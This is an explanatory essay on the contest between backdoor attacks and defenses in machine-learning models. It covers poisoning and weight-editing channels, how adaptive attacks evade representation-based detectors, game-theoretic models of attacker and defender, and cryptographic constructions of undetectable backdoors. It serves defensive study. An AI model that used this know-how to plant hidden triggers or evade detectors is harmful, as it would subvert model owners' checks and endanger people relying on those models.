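# Does the Contest Between Backdoor Attacks and Defenses Favor the Attacker?

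## What a backdoor contest is and who moves when

A backdoor is behavior that someone has added to a machine-learning model and that appears only on inputs carrying a secret trigger. The model works normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing gives its owner no reason for suspicion. The attacker plants the backdoor, and the defender tries to prevent, detect or neutralize it. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which tests attacks and defenses side by side, describes the research on both sides as a constant arms race. Many researchers expect the attacker to win, because an attacker can study each published defense and then design around it. How far they are right depends on what "winning" means and on who has to commit first.

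### A sticker on a stop sign

In the standard example, from *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built a neural network that recognizes US traffic signs. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of labeled examples. The researchers added pictures of stop signs with a small yellow square on them to the training examples and labeled them as speed-limit signs. The trained network classified about 90% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary pictures was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the mislabeled pictures. They then stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labeled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

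A customer who checked this network on a private set of test pictures would have accepted it, because none of those pictures would contain the yellow square. The square is the trigger, the input feature or condition that switches the backdoor on. Gu and colleagues define a trigger as any secret property of the input that the attacker chooses, so it need not be a visible mark.

A backdoor can reach a model through three entry channels. The attacker may add examples to the training data, alter the training procedure by changing the learning algorithm's settings, or change the weights directly by hand. The training procedure also involves random choices, which an attacker can manipulate. The taxonomy of machine learning attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes one that tampers with the randomness of training to lower a model's accuracy on chosen classes. Changing the weights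 directly has recently become easier. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) investigates whether a general-purpose language model can write the necessary weight changes from a plain-language instruction, with no poisoned data and no further training.

The channel an attacker uses to insert a backdoor determines which checks can detect it. A defender who inspects every training example won't find an edit someone made to the weights after training.

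### What the defender may be trying to do

"Defense" covers five different tasks, and a defender can fail at one of them and succeed at another.

| Task | What the defender works with | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the backdoor out | Training data, code and control of the training run | No backdoor enters the model |
| Scan the model | The finished model, with no particular input in hand | A correct verdict, backdoored or clean |
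| Catch the trigger at run time | A model in use and one incoming input | An alarm on triggering inputs and none on ordinary ones |
| Reconstruct the trigger | The finished model | The rule that decides which inputs are triggers |
| Remove the backdoor | The finished model, usually with some clean data | A trigger that no longer works, and little loss of ordinary accuracy |

*TrojanZoo* shows that a defense can do well at one task without doing well at another, or even attempting it. The scanner that separated backdoored models most sharply from clean ones was worse at recovering the trigger than two scanners with weaker detection scores. One removal method, a form of retraining, cut the success rate of all eight attacks by more than 80 percentage points without first detecting a backdoor. It also lowered accuracy on clean images by about 11 points.

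A detector's true-positive rate is the share of backdoored models (or triggering inputs) that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean ones that it flags wrongly. Neither means much alone, because a detector that flags everything has a perfect true-positive rate. When Pang and colleagues held the false-positive rate of one run-time filter at 5%, its true-positive rate ranged from 7% to 99% depending on the attack. Even a 5% false-positive rate is high for a filter on a busy system, because it would stop 50,000 out of a million ordinary inputs. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues complain in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) that almost all papers proposing defenses test them only on backdoored models and omit the false-positive rate.

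A defender's options also depend on access to the model. White-box access means seeing all the model's weights and internal activity, while black-box access means seeing only its inputs and outputs. Much of the security literature uses these terms for the attacker's access, but in a backdoor contest the attacker has often built the model, and the defender's access is what varies. A company that rents a model over the internet, for example, has black-box access and cannot scan the weights.

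### The attacker who knows the defense

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must remain secure even if its design falls into enemy hands. Only the key, which is small and easy to change, should need to stay secret. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies the same rule to machine learning, where whoever proposes a defense should assume that the opponent knows exactly how it works. A defender may still keep a secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random noise drawn afresh for each input meets this standard, but a fixed random vector added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction.

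An adaptive attacker uses this knowledge to design the backdoor against the defense. Carlini and colleagues regard a test against any weaker attacker as a bare minimum that gives almost no evidence about later attacks. Published results support this view. Pang and colleagues found most individual backdoor defenses vulnerable to adaptive attacks, and the best-known defenses to fail this way are detectors for image classifiers. In the related field of defending language models against malicious prompts, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second*, most of them with success rates above 90%.

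Kerckhoffs's rule assumes that the attacker knows every detector that exists when the backdoored model is released, but the attacker cannot know detectors invented later.

### Three claims in one

The statement "the attacker wins" can mean at least three things:

- (a) For every known detector, some backdoor evades it.
- (b) Some backdoor evades every efficient detector, meaning every detector that finishes in a feasible amount of time.
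- (c) In practice, attacking costs less than defending.

The broken defenses are evidence for (a), but (a) does not imply (b). In rock, paper, scissors, for example, every move loses to some other move, but no move beats all the others.

Pichler and colleagues give a formal version of the same point. In their model, a set of training examples is drawn either from a clean source or from a mixture in which a fraction γ of the examples comes from a poisoned source, and a detector has to decide which. A number β between 0 and 1 limits how much the clean and poisoned sources may overlap. They first consider a detector that is built without knowledge of the attack but has the training examples and a complete description of the clean source. If the number of possible examples is infinite and β is above zero, then for any such detector there is a clean source and a way of poisoning it that make the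 detector no better than guessing, with an error of one half. If the number of possible examples is finite, the detector can do better, but to bring its error close to zero the training set must contain about β times as many examples as there are possible examples. This is infeasible for anything except the smallest tables of data, since even a grayscale image of 28 by 28 pixels can take 256 to the power of 784 values.

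If the detector is also given a description of the poisoned source, the best detector needs only one training example to bring its error down to (1 − γ + γβ)/2 or less. When a tenth of the data is poisoned and β is also a tenth, this bound is 45.5%, only slightly better than a coin toss, but more examples reduce the error further. So some poisoning defeats every attack-ignorant detector, but a detector built for that poisoning can beat it. This doesn't refute (b), because the informed detector has the training data and unlimited computing time, but it shows that (b) needs its own proof. Cryptographers have provided such proofs for certain constructions, under stated assumptions about which problems are hard to compute.

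Claim (c) is about money, time and access, and neither of the other two claims settles it. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power because they were testing whether a defense could be broken, not how much work it took. The limited evidence on what attacks require is mixed. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) reports that editing the weights takes a handful of samples and very little computing, while poisoning the data takes many samples and a round of retraining. But an attacker who edits the weights must also get hold of the model and then get the altered copy into use, and computing hours don't measure that effort. NIST considers poisoning hard to carry out in the real world because the attacker similarly needs some control over training.

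Pang and colleagues timed defenses for small image classifiers on a single graphics card. The run-time filter took about a fifth of a second per input, a well-known scanner took half an hour per model, and the retraining method took nearly five hours. NIST mentions another kind of scanner that requires its user to train thousands of comparison models first.

Even an undetectable backdoor may therefore not be worth planting if the attacker has to infiltrate a well-guarded training run. Likewise, a good detector could exist but be too expensive to run on every model.

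### Who has to commit first

Across rounds of research, the attacker moves last. A defender publishes a detector, then an attacker reads the paper and designs the next backdoor to account for it. People who say the attacker must win usually have this order in mind.

Within a single deployment, by contrast, the attacker moves first. The attacker must choose a set of weights and release them, and can't change them afterwards. The defender can keep a copy and test it with any detector invented later. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) rely on this order in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* to justify studying detection at run time. They argue that if the attacker has only one chance to modify the model, detecting the trigger when it is used is enough, and amounts to letting the defender modify the model after the attacker has finished.

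*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) applies the argument to a case where the attacker is the more sympathetic side. Companies collect photographs from the web to train facial recognition systems. Two free tools, Fawkes and LowKey, let people alter their photographs almost invisibly before posting them, so that a system trained on the altered photographs would fail to recognize the same person in an unaltered one. In the paper's terms, the person posting is the attacker, because they poison the training data, and the company is the defender.

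Earlier work treated this as a one-round game in which the user poisons the pictures, the company trains on them, and someone measures the errors. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues considered many rounds, in which users keep posting pictures, the company keeps collecting them, and both may change their methods. If the company finds a way of training that resists every alteration used so far, it can train on the pictures it already has and ignore all newer ones until it can resist those too. A face changes slowly, so the old pictures remain good enough. The user's alteration must therefore defeat every future system, even though the user can't change it once the company has the picture.

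In the experiments, the tools worked at first. One standard recognition system misidentified their users 55 to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for people who had done nothing. The researchers then ran the public tools on a collection of other people's faces and trained the system on the results, after which its error rate for users of the tools was no higher than for anyone else. A company that knew nothing about the tools could wait for newer recognition systems. Fawkes, released in July 2020, failed against a system published in March 2021, and LowKey failed against one that the researchers built on CLIP, an image model from OpenAI. Users also could not restore their protection later by updating the tool. An updated Fawkes produced a 100% error rate on one system when a user had altered every picture with it, but only 6% when half of the pictures carried the older alteration.

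The dates don't fit the argument neatly. The first version of Fawkes failed against systems that predated it, and the updated version came out a month after the system that defeated it. A side experiment on general image recognition gives clearer evidence about the effect of time. Alterations computed against the best models of 2015 fooled other models of that period but had almost no effect on later ones.

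A released set of weights, like a posted photograph, stays fixed while the other side can develop new methods. But the company could train against Fawkes because Fawkes was public, whereas someone who plants a backdoor can keep the method private. The defender is therefore mostly left to wait for better detectors. Waiting doesn't help against a backdoor of the kind described in (b), because later detectors will also fail as long as the hardness assumption holds.

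Waiting also helps the owner of a model less than it helps a company collecting faces. A photograph of someone at 20 still identifies that person at 30, so the company loses little by waiting. A backdoor, however, may have to work only once. If it has already made a car drive through the intersection and crash, the owner can use a scanner invented two years later to explain the accident and take the remaining copies of the model off the road, but cannot undo the harm. Moving last helps the defender only if the move comes before the trigger is used, or at least before most of the damage is done.

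The argument also fails when the attacker can reach the model again. NIST describes attacks on Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal. In each case, the attackers prepared poisoned samples after the system's release and relied on its continuous updates to absorb them. Not all of these attacks were backdoors, but the same order of moves applies to backdoors. Each update gives the attacker a new move, made with knowledge of every detector published in the meantime. The face-recognition company could refuse new pictures without losing anything, but a spam filter that stops learning soon lets ordinary spam through.

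## Backdoor detectors for image classifiers and the attackers who knew them

An image classifier passes a picture through a series of layers, and each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, called the picture's representation at that layer. Two pictures that the network treats alike have similar representations, even if they look different to a person. In 2018 two groups of researchers used representations to find poisoned training pictures. Researchers have since attacked and repaired this idea several times, but every version of the defense assumes that poisoned pictures have distinguishable representations from clean ones.

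### Two groups under one label

Tran, Li and Madry proposed one of these detectors in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). The defender first trains a network on all the training data, including the attacker's poisoned examples. For each label, the defender then collects the pictures' representations from a late layer, finds the direction along which they vary most, and scores each picture by its distance from the average along that direction. The defender deletes the pictures with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

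In the traffic-sign example, the pictures labeled as speed limits would include real speed-limit signs and stop signs with a yellow square. The network recognizes the stop signs by the square, so it represents them differently from the real speed-limit signs. If a share ε of the pictures under a label is poisoned and the two groups' averages lie a distance d apart, the gap adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the line between them. With 5% of the pictures poisoned, a gap of 4.6 standard deviations doubles the variance, and the direction of greatest variation will probably point from one group to the other. A gap of one standard deviation adds less than 5%, which is easy to miss.

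Activation clustering, which Bryant Chen and colleagues proposed in the same year, uses the same kind of data but sorts the representations under each label into two clusters. For a clean label, this usually splits a single group of points into similar halves. When a label contains poisoned examples, one cluster tends to be small and distinct, and the defender inspects or discards it.

Both detectors need a wide gap between the groups, but a backdoor works as long as pictures with the trigger end up with the wrong label. According to *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the gap arises because a backdoored network often learns the trigger so strongly that it outweighs the rest of the picture. An attacker who weakens that signal, but not so far that the label changes back, keeps the backdoor and removes the gap.

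Tan and Shokri built such an attack in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2020). Their attacker controls training and teaches the network to represent triggering and clean pictures alike. Qi and colleagues then showed in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2023) that an attacker can succeed by poisoning the data, without controlling training. Their two attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, poison it so that the network learns a weaker and less regular link between the trigger and the label. In both papers the attackers knew the defenses and designed against the detectors' shared assumption that the network represents the two kinds of pictures differently, so one change to the backdoor worked against a family of defenses.

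### Following a picture from layer to layer

Mo and several of the same colleagues had meanwhile developed a detector called Topological Evolution Dynamics, or TED, which looks at every layer. TED checks incoming images while the model is in use, whereas spectral signatures and activation clustering clean up training data.

At every layer, TED ranks a set of clean reference pictures by closeness to the incoming picture and records the rank of the nearest one with the predicted label. An ordinary speed-limit sign has other speed-limit signs near the top of the ranking at most layers. A stop sign with a yellow square is close to other stop signs in the early layers and to speed-limit signs only later, so its sequence of ranks is an outlier. Because TED uses ranks instead of distances, an attacker can't defeat it merely by reducing the distance between triggered and clean pictures.

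Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch still defeated TED. Mo and colleagues found two reasons. TED's overall ranking was too coarse to detect the small deviations these attacks leave, and TED weighted all layers equally, so the many uninformative layers obscured the few revealing ones. The researchers' revised version, TED-LaST, uses the reference pictures' labels to trace each picture's path through the layers in more detail. A picture with the trigger usually travels further because it starts in its true class and ends in the attacker's. TED-LaST also gives more weight to the most informative layers.

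They tested TED-LaST on three image collections, against existing attacks and stronger ones of their own, in which the same trigger can lead to different wrong labels. Its precision was above 90% and its F1 score above 85% against all of them. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that carry a trigger, and F1 combines precision with the true-positive rate. A detector exactly at both thresholds would miss about one in five pictures with a trigger. Precision depends on how common triggers are in the test. If half the test pictures carried one, that detector would wrongly flag about 9% of the clean ones, too many for a filter on a busy system.

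The dates complicate the argument that time favors the defender. Qi and colleagues designed their attacks against older detectors and published them before TED appeared. TED should therefore have had the advantage over a backdoor already fixed in place, but it failed because it still relied on a weaker version of the old assumption. TED-LaST did catch these backdoors, about two years after they were published. An owner who kept a model poisoned in 2023 could detect the backdoor with TED-LaST today, provided someone sends an input containing the trigger.

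TED-LaST's developers ran their tests before any outsider had read the paper, so the results can't show how it fares against an attacker who knows it. The tricks they considered also work by poisoning data, and an attacker who controls the training, like Tan and Shokri's, has more options. *TED++* (2025), another detector in the same line, explicitly limits the attacker to poisoning data and gives the defender white-box access and at least two clean examples of every class.

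### What happened outside the usual test sets

This line of work is a small part of the field. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, with shares of about 67% at the security conferences and 55% at the AI conferences. The review's introduction says that researchers "almost never" test defenses this way, which doesn't fit its own count, though about 77 of the papers did not consider an adaptive attacker.

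The test data were mostly easy. Researchers tested more than 73% of the defenses on MNIST, which has small grayscale pictures of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, which has small color pictures of ten kinds of object. Only about a fifth of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in a thousand classes. The newest of the five attacks used most often in the tests dated from 2021.

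Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, testing a selection of published defenses against five common attacks on four network designs. None of the attacks was tailored to a particular defense. On MNIST, the best defense kept accuracy at about 99% and cut the trigger's success rate to below 10%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the most reliable defense left the trigger working about a quarter of the time, with accuracy in the 60s or 70s on most network designs. On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift worked, keeping accuracy at roughly 66 to 80% and reducing the trigger's success rate to 1% or less. The other defenses failed to stop the backdoor, ruined the classifier or did not finish running. But a buyer could not have relied on Metasift either, because it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 to about 12%.

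Spectral signatures also did badly. On CIFAR-100, the trigger still worked 41% of the time after the defense when the attacker had poisoned 0.5% of the training data, and 95% of the time when the attacker had poisoned 20%. The small size of CIFAR-100's classes probably explains part of this. Each class has only 500 training pictures, so an attacker who relabels 1% of the whole dataset as one class adds as many poisoned pictures to it as there are real ones. At 20%, the poisoned pictures outnumber the real ones by 20 to one, so the real pictures become the outliers and the defense is liable to delete them.

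These results come from the defenses' default settings, and Abad and colleagues accept that better tuning would probably have helped several of them. Even so, the results change how one should read the record of broken detectors. A defense that fails on a larger image dataset against an attack from 2017 was never a good defense for that setting, so its failure doesn't show that attackers win by moving last.

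### Why every detector needs an assumption

The theorem by Pichler and colleagues discussed earlier shows that, with one exception, any detector of poisoned data must rely on an assumption that an attacker can violate.

In their definition, a fair coin decides whether the training set is clean or poisoned, and the detector's risk is the probability that it gives the wrong verdict. An α-error detector keeps its risk at or below α for every pair of clean and poisoned sources whose total variation distance is at least 1 − β. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to the same set of examples, and it ranges from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources with no overlap.

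The impossibility result also applies to real detectors, which have less information than the detector in the theorem. A scanner may have only the trained model and a handful of clean examples, and the theorem's detector could do anything the scanner could.

A lottery shows how the proof works. The clean source draws tickets numbered from one to a million, all equally likely. The attacker secretly picks 10,000 of the numbers and draws only from those. The distance between the two sources is 0.99 out of a possible 1. The detector sees 20 tickets and has to identify their source. Without the secret list, the only clue is a repeated number, which turns up among 20 poisoned tickets less than 2% of the time. Otherwise, the tickets look exactly like a clean draw. Averaged over all possible lists, any detector errs at least 49% of the time, so for some list it errs at least that often. A detector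 that has the list is practically never wrong, since 20 clean tickets would almost never all be on it.

The exception is data with few possible values. Suppose that the clean source is a fair die and that the attacker replaces half the rolls with sixes. A defender who has never heard of this attack can simply count the faces. Pichler and colleagues prove that counting achieves an error below α whenever

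α > 2K · exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)² / K²),

where K is the number of possible values, N the number of examples and γ the poisoned share. With K = 6, γ = 0.5 and β = 0.2, 617 rolls bring the error below 5%, and the guarantee holds for any replacement source at least 0.8 away from a fair die. Pictures are at the other extreme. For an error of 10% and β = 0.001, the number of training examples must be at least about 100,000 for a table of heart-disease records, and at least 10 to the power of 942 for MNIST.

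The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because a network trained on the poisoned data need not learn a working backdoor. A real attacker has to teach the network something, and that may leave traces that an arbitrary change in the data would not. Pichler and colleagues do give a toy example in which the poisoning also moves a classifier's decision boundary, but there the attacker knows exactly which statistic the detector computes and poisons half the data. They also write that detection can work in specific scenarios. Their result does establish that a backdoor detector for images must assume something about the data or the attack, such as separability.

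### Two games with opposite winners

*Game of Trojans* (Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) models the contest as a game in which both sides keep adapting. The detectors in the paper scan a finished model with only black-box access, meaning they use only its outputs. The main detector, MNTD, is a neural network. Its builder trains many clean and many backdoored models, gives them all random inputs, and trains MNTD to distinguish the clean models' outputs from those of the backdoored models.

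The defender moves by retraining the detector and the attacker by retraining the backdoored model. If h(z) is the detector's estimate of the probability that an output z came from a clean model, the payoff is

E[log(1 − h(z from a backdoored model))] + E[log h(z from a clean model)] + the model's errors on triggering and clean inputs.

The defender tries to maximize this quantity, and the attacker tries to minimize it. An "error" on a triggering input here means failing to give the attacker's label. Sahabandu and colleagues prove that at the optimal solution the outputs of backdoored and clean models follow the same distribution, so the detector does no better than chance. This is possible because random inputs hardly ever contain the trigger, so the two kinds of model can agree on them and differ on inputs that do contain it.

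They also played 20 rounds on three image collections and one collection of spoken commands. The table gives the detector's AUC, the probability that it rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. A "pasted" trigger covers part of the input, while a "blended" one is partly transparent.

| Data and trigger | Ordinary backdoor | Attacker moves last | Defender moves last |
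|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pasted | 0.998 | 0 | 0.623 |
| MNIST, blended | 1.000 | 0 | 0.831 |
| CIFAR-10, pasted | 0.978 | 0 | 0.883 |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 0.966 | 0 | 0.878 |
| CIFAR-100, pasted | 0.986 | 0 | 0.781 |
| CIFAR-100, blended | 0.938 | 0 | 0.866 |
| Speech, pasted | 0.994 | 0.036 | 0.277 |
| Speech, blended | 0.999 | 0 | 0.753 |

If the outputs had become identical, as in the theorem, the scores would be near 0.5. A score of zero means that the detector gets every comparison wrong, so a defender who reversed its verdicts would catch every backdoored model. The attacker had overshot against one version of the detector. After one more round of retraining, the detector's scores recovered to between 0.62 and 0.88 on images, which could not happen at the equilibrium the theorem describes. In these experiments, the advantage went largely to whoever moved last. But for its last move,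 the defender trained on backdoored models from the attacker's latest round, which a real defender seldom has.

In *Strategic safeguarding*, Kallas, Le Roux and colleagues (2024) study a game in which the attacker and defender each choose a strategy once, at the same time. The attacker adds a faint wave or ramp of brightness to training pictures of the digit 3 in MNIST, leaves the labels correct, and later adds the same pattern to other digits so that the network classifies them as 3s. The attacker chooses how strong the pattern is in training and in use and, in the larger versions of the game, what share of the 3s to poison. The defender estimates the pattern and chooses how strongly to subtract it from incoming pictures and, in the largest version, how often to do so. The attacker's payoff is the trigger's success rate after this filtering, or zero if accuracy falls below 90%, because the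 defender then refuses to deploy the model. The defender's payoff is the negative of the attacker's.

In most versions, the best strategy for both players was to randomize. The network learns more from a stronger pattern, but the defender can also estimate that pattern more easily. When the defender deployed the model, the trigger succeeded about 9 to 12% of the time, roughly the rate of guessing among ten digits, so the defender won on that measure. The paper reports negative payoffs for the attacker, which its own definition doesn't allow, but the success rates are clear enough.

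The rules of the game contributed a lot to this victory. Kallas and colleagues build the defender's estimate by adding noise to the attacker's actual pattern, so the defender starts out knowing much of it. The attack was also weak. In the simplest version with the wave pattern, even the attacker's best combination of choices succeeded only about 16% of the time. In a third of the settings for that version, the game ended with a rejected model, usually because the defender's filter had damaged the model's accuracy. The payoff counts this as a success for the defender and includes no penalty for having no model to use.

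In Sahabandu and colleagues' game, the attacker trains the model and can test it against the detector before release, whereas in Kallas and colleagues' game, the attacker can only alter the data and has to commit without seeing the defender's choice. Neither game shows which side wins in general, but together they suggest that access and information affect the outcome more than any built-in advantage of attack.

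### How much the broken detectors prove

The long list of broken defenses, which people who expect the attacker to win usually cite, is a biased sample because researchers who try to break a detector and fail usually have nothing to publish. If 20 teams attacked 20 detectors and half of them failed, the literature would contain ten breaks and no failures. We therefore can't infer the share of serious attacks that succeed from the number of published breaks.

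Papers that propose defenses have the opposite bias. The researchers choose which attacks to report, and many choose old ones. When they do include an adaptive attacker, they have usually designed it themselves and have little reason to make it as strong as a hostile outsider would. The roughly 77 papers without any adaptive test count for neither side, because they don't show whether their detectors would withstand an adaptive attack.

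Evading a detector can also make the backdoored model perform worse, which a simple count of evasions leaves out. On MNIST, Sahabandu and colleagues' attacker lost almost no performance. On the speech data, however, evasion lowered the model's ordinary accuracy from about 83% to 75% or less, and on CIFAR-100 from about 48% to between 43 and 45%. With blended triggers, the backdoor's success rate fell from 96 to 89% on CIFAR-10 and from almost 100 to 91% on CIFAR-100. A buyer who knows what accuracy to expect might reject the speech model without running any detector. Preparing the attack took 46 to 78 hours of training, depending on the data, which is modest for a determined attacker.

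Hong, Carlini and Kurakin nevertheless claimed in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) that no complete defense will ever exist against backdoors inserted by changing a network's weights directly. Their own backdoors evaded many detection and removal methods, and the trigger's success rate stayed above 96% on four datasets.

If "complete" means that one defense stops every handcrafted backdoor, they are probably right, and the history of the separability detectors supports them. But this is claim (a) extended to future detectors. Some other detector could still catch each backdoor, as TED-LaST eventually caught Adap-Blend, and the claim doesn't settle how many attackers an incomplete defense would stop or deter. It is also a forecast based on a handful of broken methods. Pichler and colleagues' theorem can't prove it, because the theorem concerns the difference between two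 sources of training data, and a handcrafted backdoor needs no poisoned data. A proof for altered weights has to rest on other grounds, such as cryptographic hardness assumptions.

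## Backdoors proved to be undetectable

Since 2022, cryptographers have proved for several kinds of model that some backdoor evades every efficient detector, including ones not yet invented. Each proof assumes that some problem is computationally hard and compares the backdoored model with a particular kind of honest model. Cryptographers widely trust most of these assumptions, but the honest models are often unusual.

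### A guessing game

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, defined undetectability by means of a game. A client names a training algorithm and pays someone else to run it. An honest trainer runs that algorithm. An attacker runs a different one, which returns a model and a secret key, and anyone with the key can change an input slightly so that the model's answer flips. Suppose that a referee tosses a fair coin, runs one of the two algorithms and gives the resulting model to a defender, who must say which algorithm produced it. The defender's advantage is

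|P(verdict "backdoored", given a backdoored model) − P(verdict "backdoored", given an honest model)|,

which is the gap between the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate. It is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for a perfect detector.

A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every efficient algorithm has a negligible advantage. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the size of the game, such as the length of the key. An advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1 divided by any fixed power of n.

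The defender in this game knows the attacker's method and lacks only the key and the attacker's random choices, whereas the defender in Pichler and colleagues' theorem knows nothing about the attack. The attacker also commits first, and the defender may then use any efficient detector, old or new. But a proof of undetectability covers only whether the defender can tell a backdoored model from a clean one. Showing that the defender also can't detect the trigger when someone uses it requires a separate proof.

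### A signature hidden in the input

No defender with only black-box access can detect the backdoor in the paper's first construction. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company adds a backdoor and sells customers a service that changes a few digits in their applications so that the bank always approves them.

The backdoor uses a digital signature, the method by which software publishers prove that an update is genuine. A signature scheme has two keys. Only the holder of the private key can sign a message, but anyone with the public key can check the signature. The attacker treats each input as having three parts: most of the application (w), a single bit that states the desired answer (y), and a block of bits where a signature could go (σ). The backdoored model then works as follows:

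- if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), output the answer that y asks for;
- otherwise, output whatever the original model would have said.

A tester can notice a difference from the original model only by submitting an input with a valid signature, and without the private key, that means forging one. An efficient tester who could tell the two models apart could therefore also forge signatures efficiently. This argument, called a reduction, shows that finding the backdoor is at least as hard as forging a signature. The construction works with any training procedure and assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

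A simplified version of the backdoor replaces the signature with 2,048 yes-or-no checks on the signs of the input values. A given input passes them all by accident with a probability of 1 in 2 to the power of 2,048, but someone who knows the checks can trigger the backdoor by changing at most 2,049 signs. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so this would affect less than 1.5% of them. However, anyone who sees enough triggering inputs can work out the checks and use the backdoor too. The signature prevents this, because seeing signed inputs doesn't help anyone sign new ones.

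A defender with white-box access is in a better position, because the procedure for checking signatures is in the model's weights and the researchers did not try to hide it. A defender who recognized it would know the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and so would have reconstructed the trigger, but still could not produce an input that activates the backdoor. Such a defender could also easily spot the paper's method for protecting a backdoor from further training, in which the attacker builds three identical copies of the network and lets them vote. A small change to any one weight never changes the outcome of the vote, so the usual training method makes no adjustments.

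### Random weights with a pattern in them

Goldwasser and colleagues used models with partly random weights to get past a defender who reads the weights. In an algorithm called random Fourier features, the first layer consists of many vectors g of random numbers, drawn from a bell curve and never trained. Each vector turns an input x into the feature cos(2π(g·x + b)), where g·x is the sum of the products of their matching entries and b is another random number. Training sets only the weight of each feature in a final sum, whose sign is the model's answer.

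The attacker runs this algorithm faithfully, on the client's own data, but draws the random vectors differently. For a secret vector s, every g·s lies very close to a half-integer such as 0.5, 1.5 or −2.5. Adding s to an input therefore moves every cosine by an odd number of half-turns, and

cos(θ + π(2j + 1)) = −cos θ

for every whole number j. All the features change sign together, so the sum does too, and the model gives the opposite answer. The entry channel is the randomness of training and nothing else. A client who verified every other step of the training would still accept the model, and would have to verify the random numbers as well.

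The attacker's vectors look like ordinary bell-curve noise from almost any direction. Along the secret direction s, they gather in thin, evenly spaced layers, so researchers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Someone who knew the direction would notice the layers at once. If s involves 100 of the input values, the layers are about a twentieth of a standard deviation apart, and the number of vectors in each layer still follows the bell curve. The overall spread along s is therefore almost normal, and a method that looks for directions of unusual variance, as spectral signatures does, can't detect it.

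Finding the pancakes without knowing their direction is a problem called continuous learning with errors. Bruna, Regev and colleagues proved in 2021 that an efficient solution to it would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the difficulty of such lattice problems. An efficient detector for the backdoor would solve continuous learning with errors. Someone with vectors of unknown origin could use them as the first layer of a model, train the model normally and run the detector on it. Plain noise would produce a clean model and pancakes a backdoored one, so the result would show where the vectors came from. The detector would therefore also give an efficient quantum algorithm for the lattice problem.

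A second construction covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The random weights vary slightly more along a secret direction that involves only a few of the inputs, and the trigger pushes an input along that direction. Detecting the extra variance is the problem of sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA. A defender with unlimited time could try every possible set of inputs, but if the direction uses 22 of 512 inputs, there are about 2 × 10^38 sets. Faster methods exist, but if the planted clique conjecture holds, none is efficient in the range the attacker would choose. The conjecture is roughly that no efficient algorithm can tell a random network of acquaintances among n people from one in which someone has planted a group of fewer than √n people who all know each other. The guarantee is weaker than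 in the lattice version, because the defender's advantage shrinks toward zero as the model grows but may not shrink fast enough to be negligible in the cryptographic sense.

In September 2026, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the lattice version with two ordinary Python numerical libraries, so the construction does not need special cryptographic software. They ran statistical tests on the models' weights and behavior and found no evidence of a difference between backdoored and clean models. These tests provide little evidence about whether the backdoor is truly undetectable, and the researchers did not try to reproduce the lattice argument.

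### A key that opens an unlocked door

An undetectable backdoor isn't necessarily useful to an attacker. Most image classifiers already have adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that fool the model even though nobody planted a backdoor. If outsiders can find these easily, holding the secret key to a backdoor gives the attacker little advantage.

Goldwasser and colleagues estimated that fooling an honest model with d input values takes a change of size about √d, while fooling a backdoored model with the key takes a change of only about d^ε, where the attacker can make ε small. With 10,000 input values and ε = 0.25, for example, the change would be 10 instead of 100. They also concluded that if some training algorithm produced only models without adversarial examples, an attacker could produce a model that looks the same but in which every input has one, so no efficient test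 of the finished model could certify that it is safe from them.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a problem with the lattice version that the cryptographers Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out. An outsider who has the model's weights but not the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the key allows. The proof of undetectability still stands, but by this measure the backdoor gives its owner no more power than anyone with the weights already has. The key could still help an accomplice who can't see the weights, but not in secret for long, because anyone who sees an input both before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

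### Larger and more realistic networks

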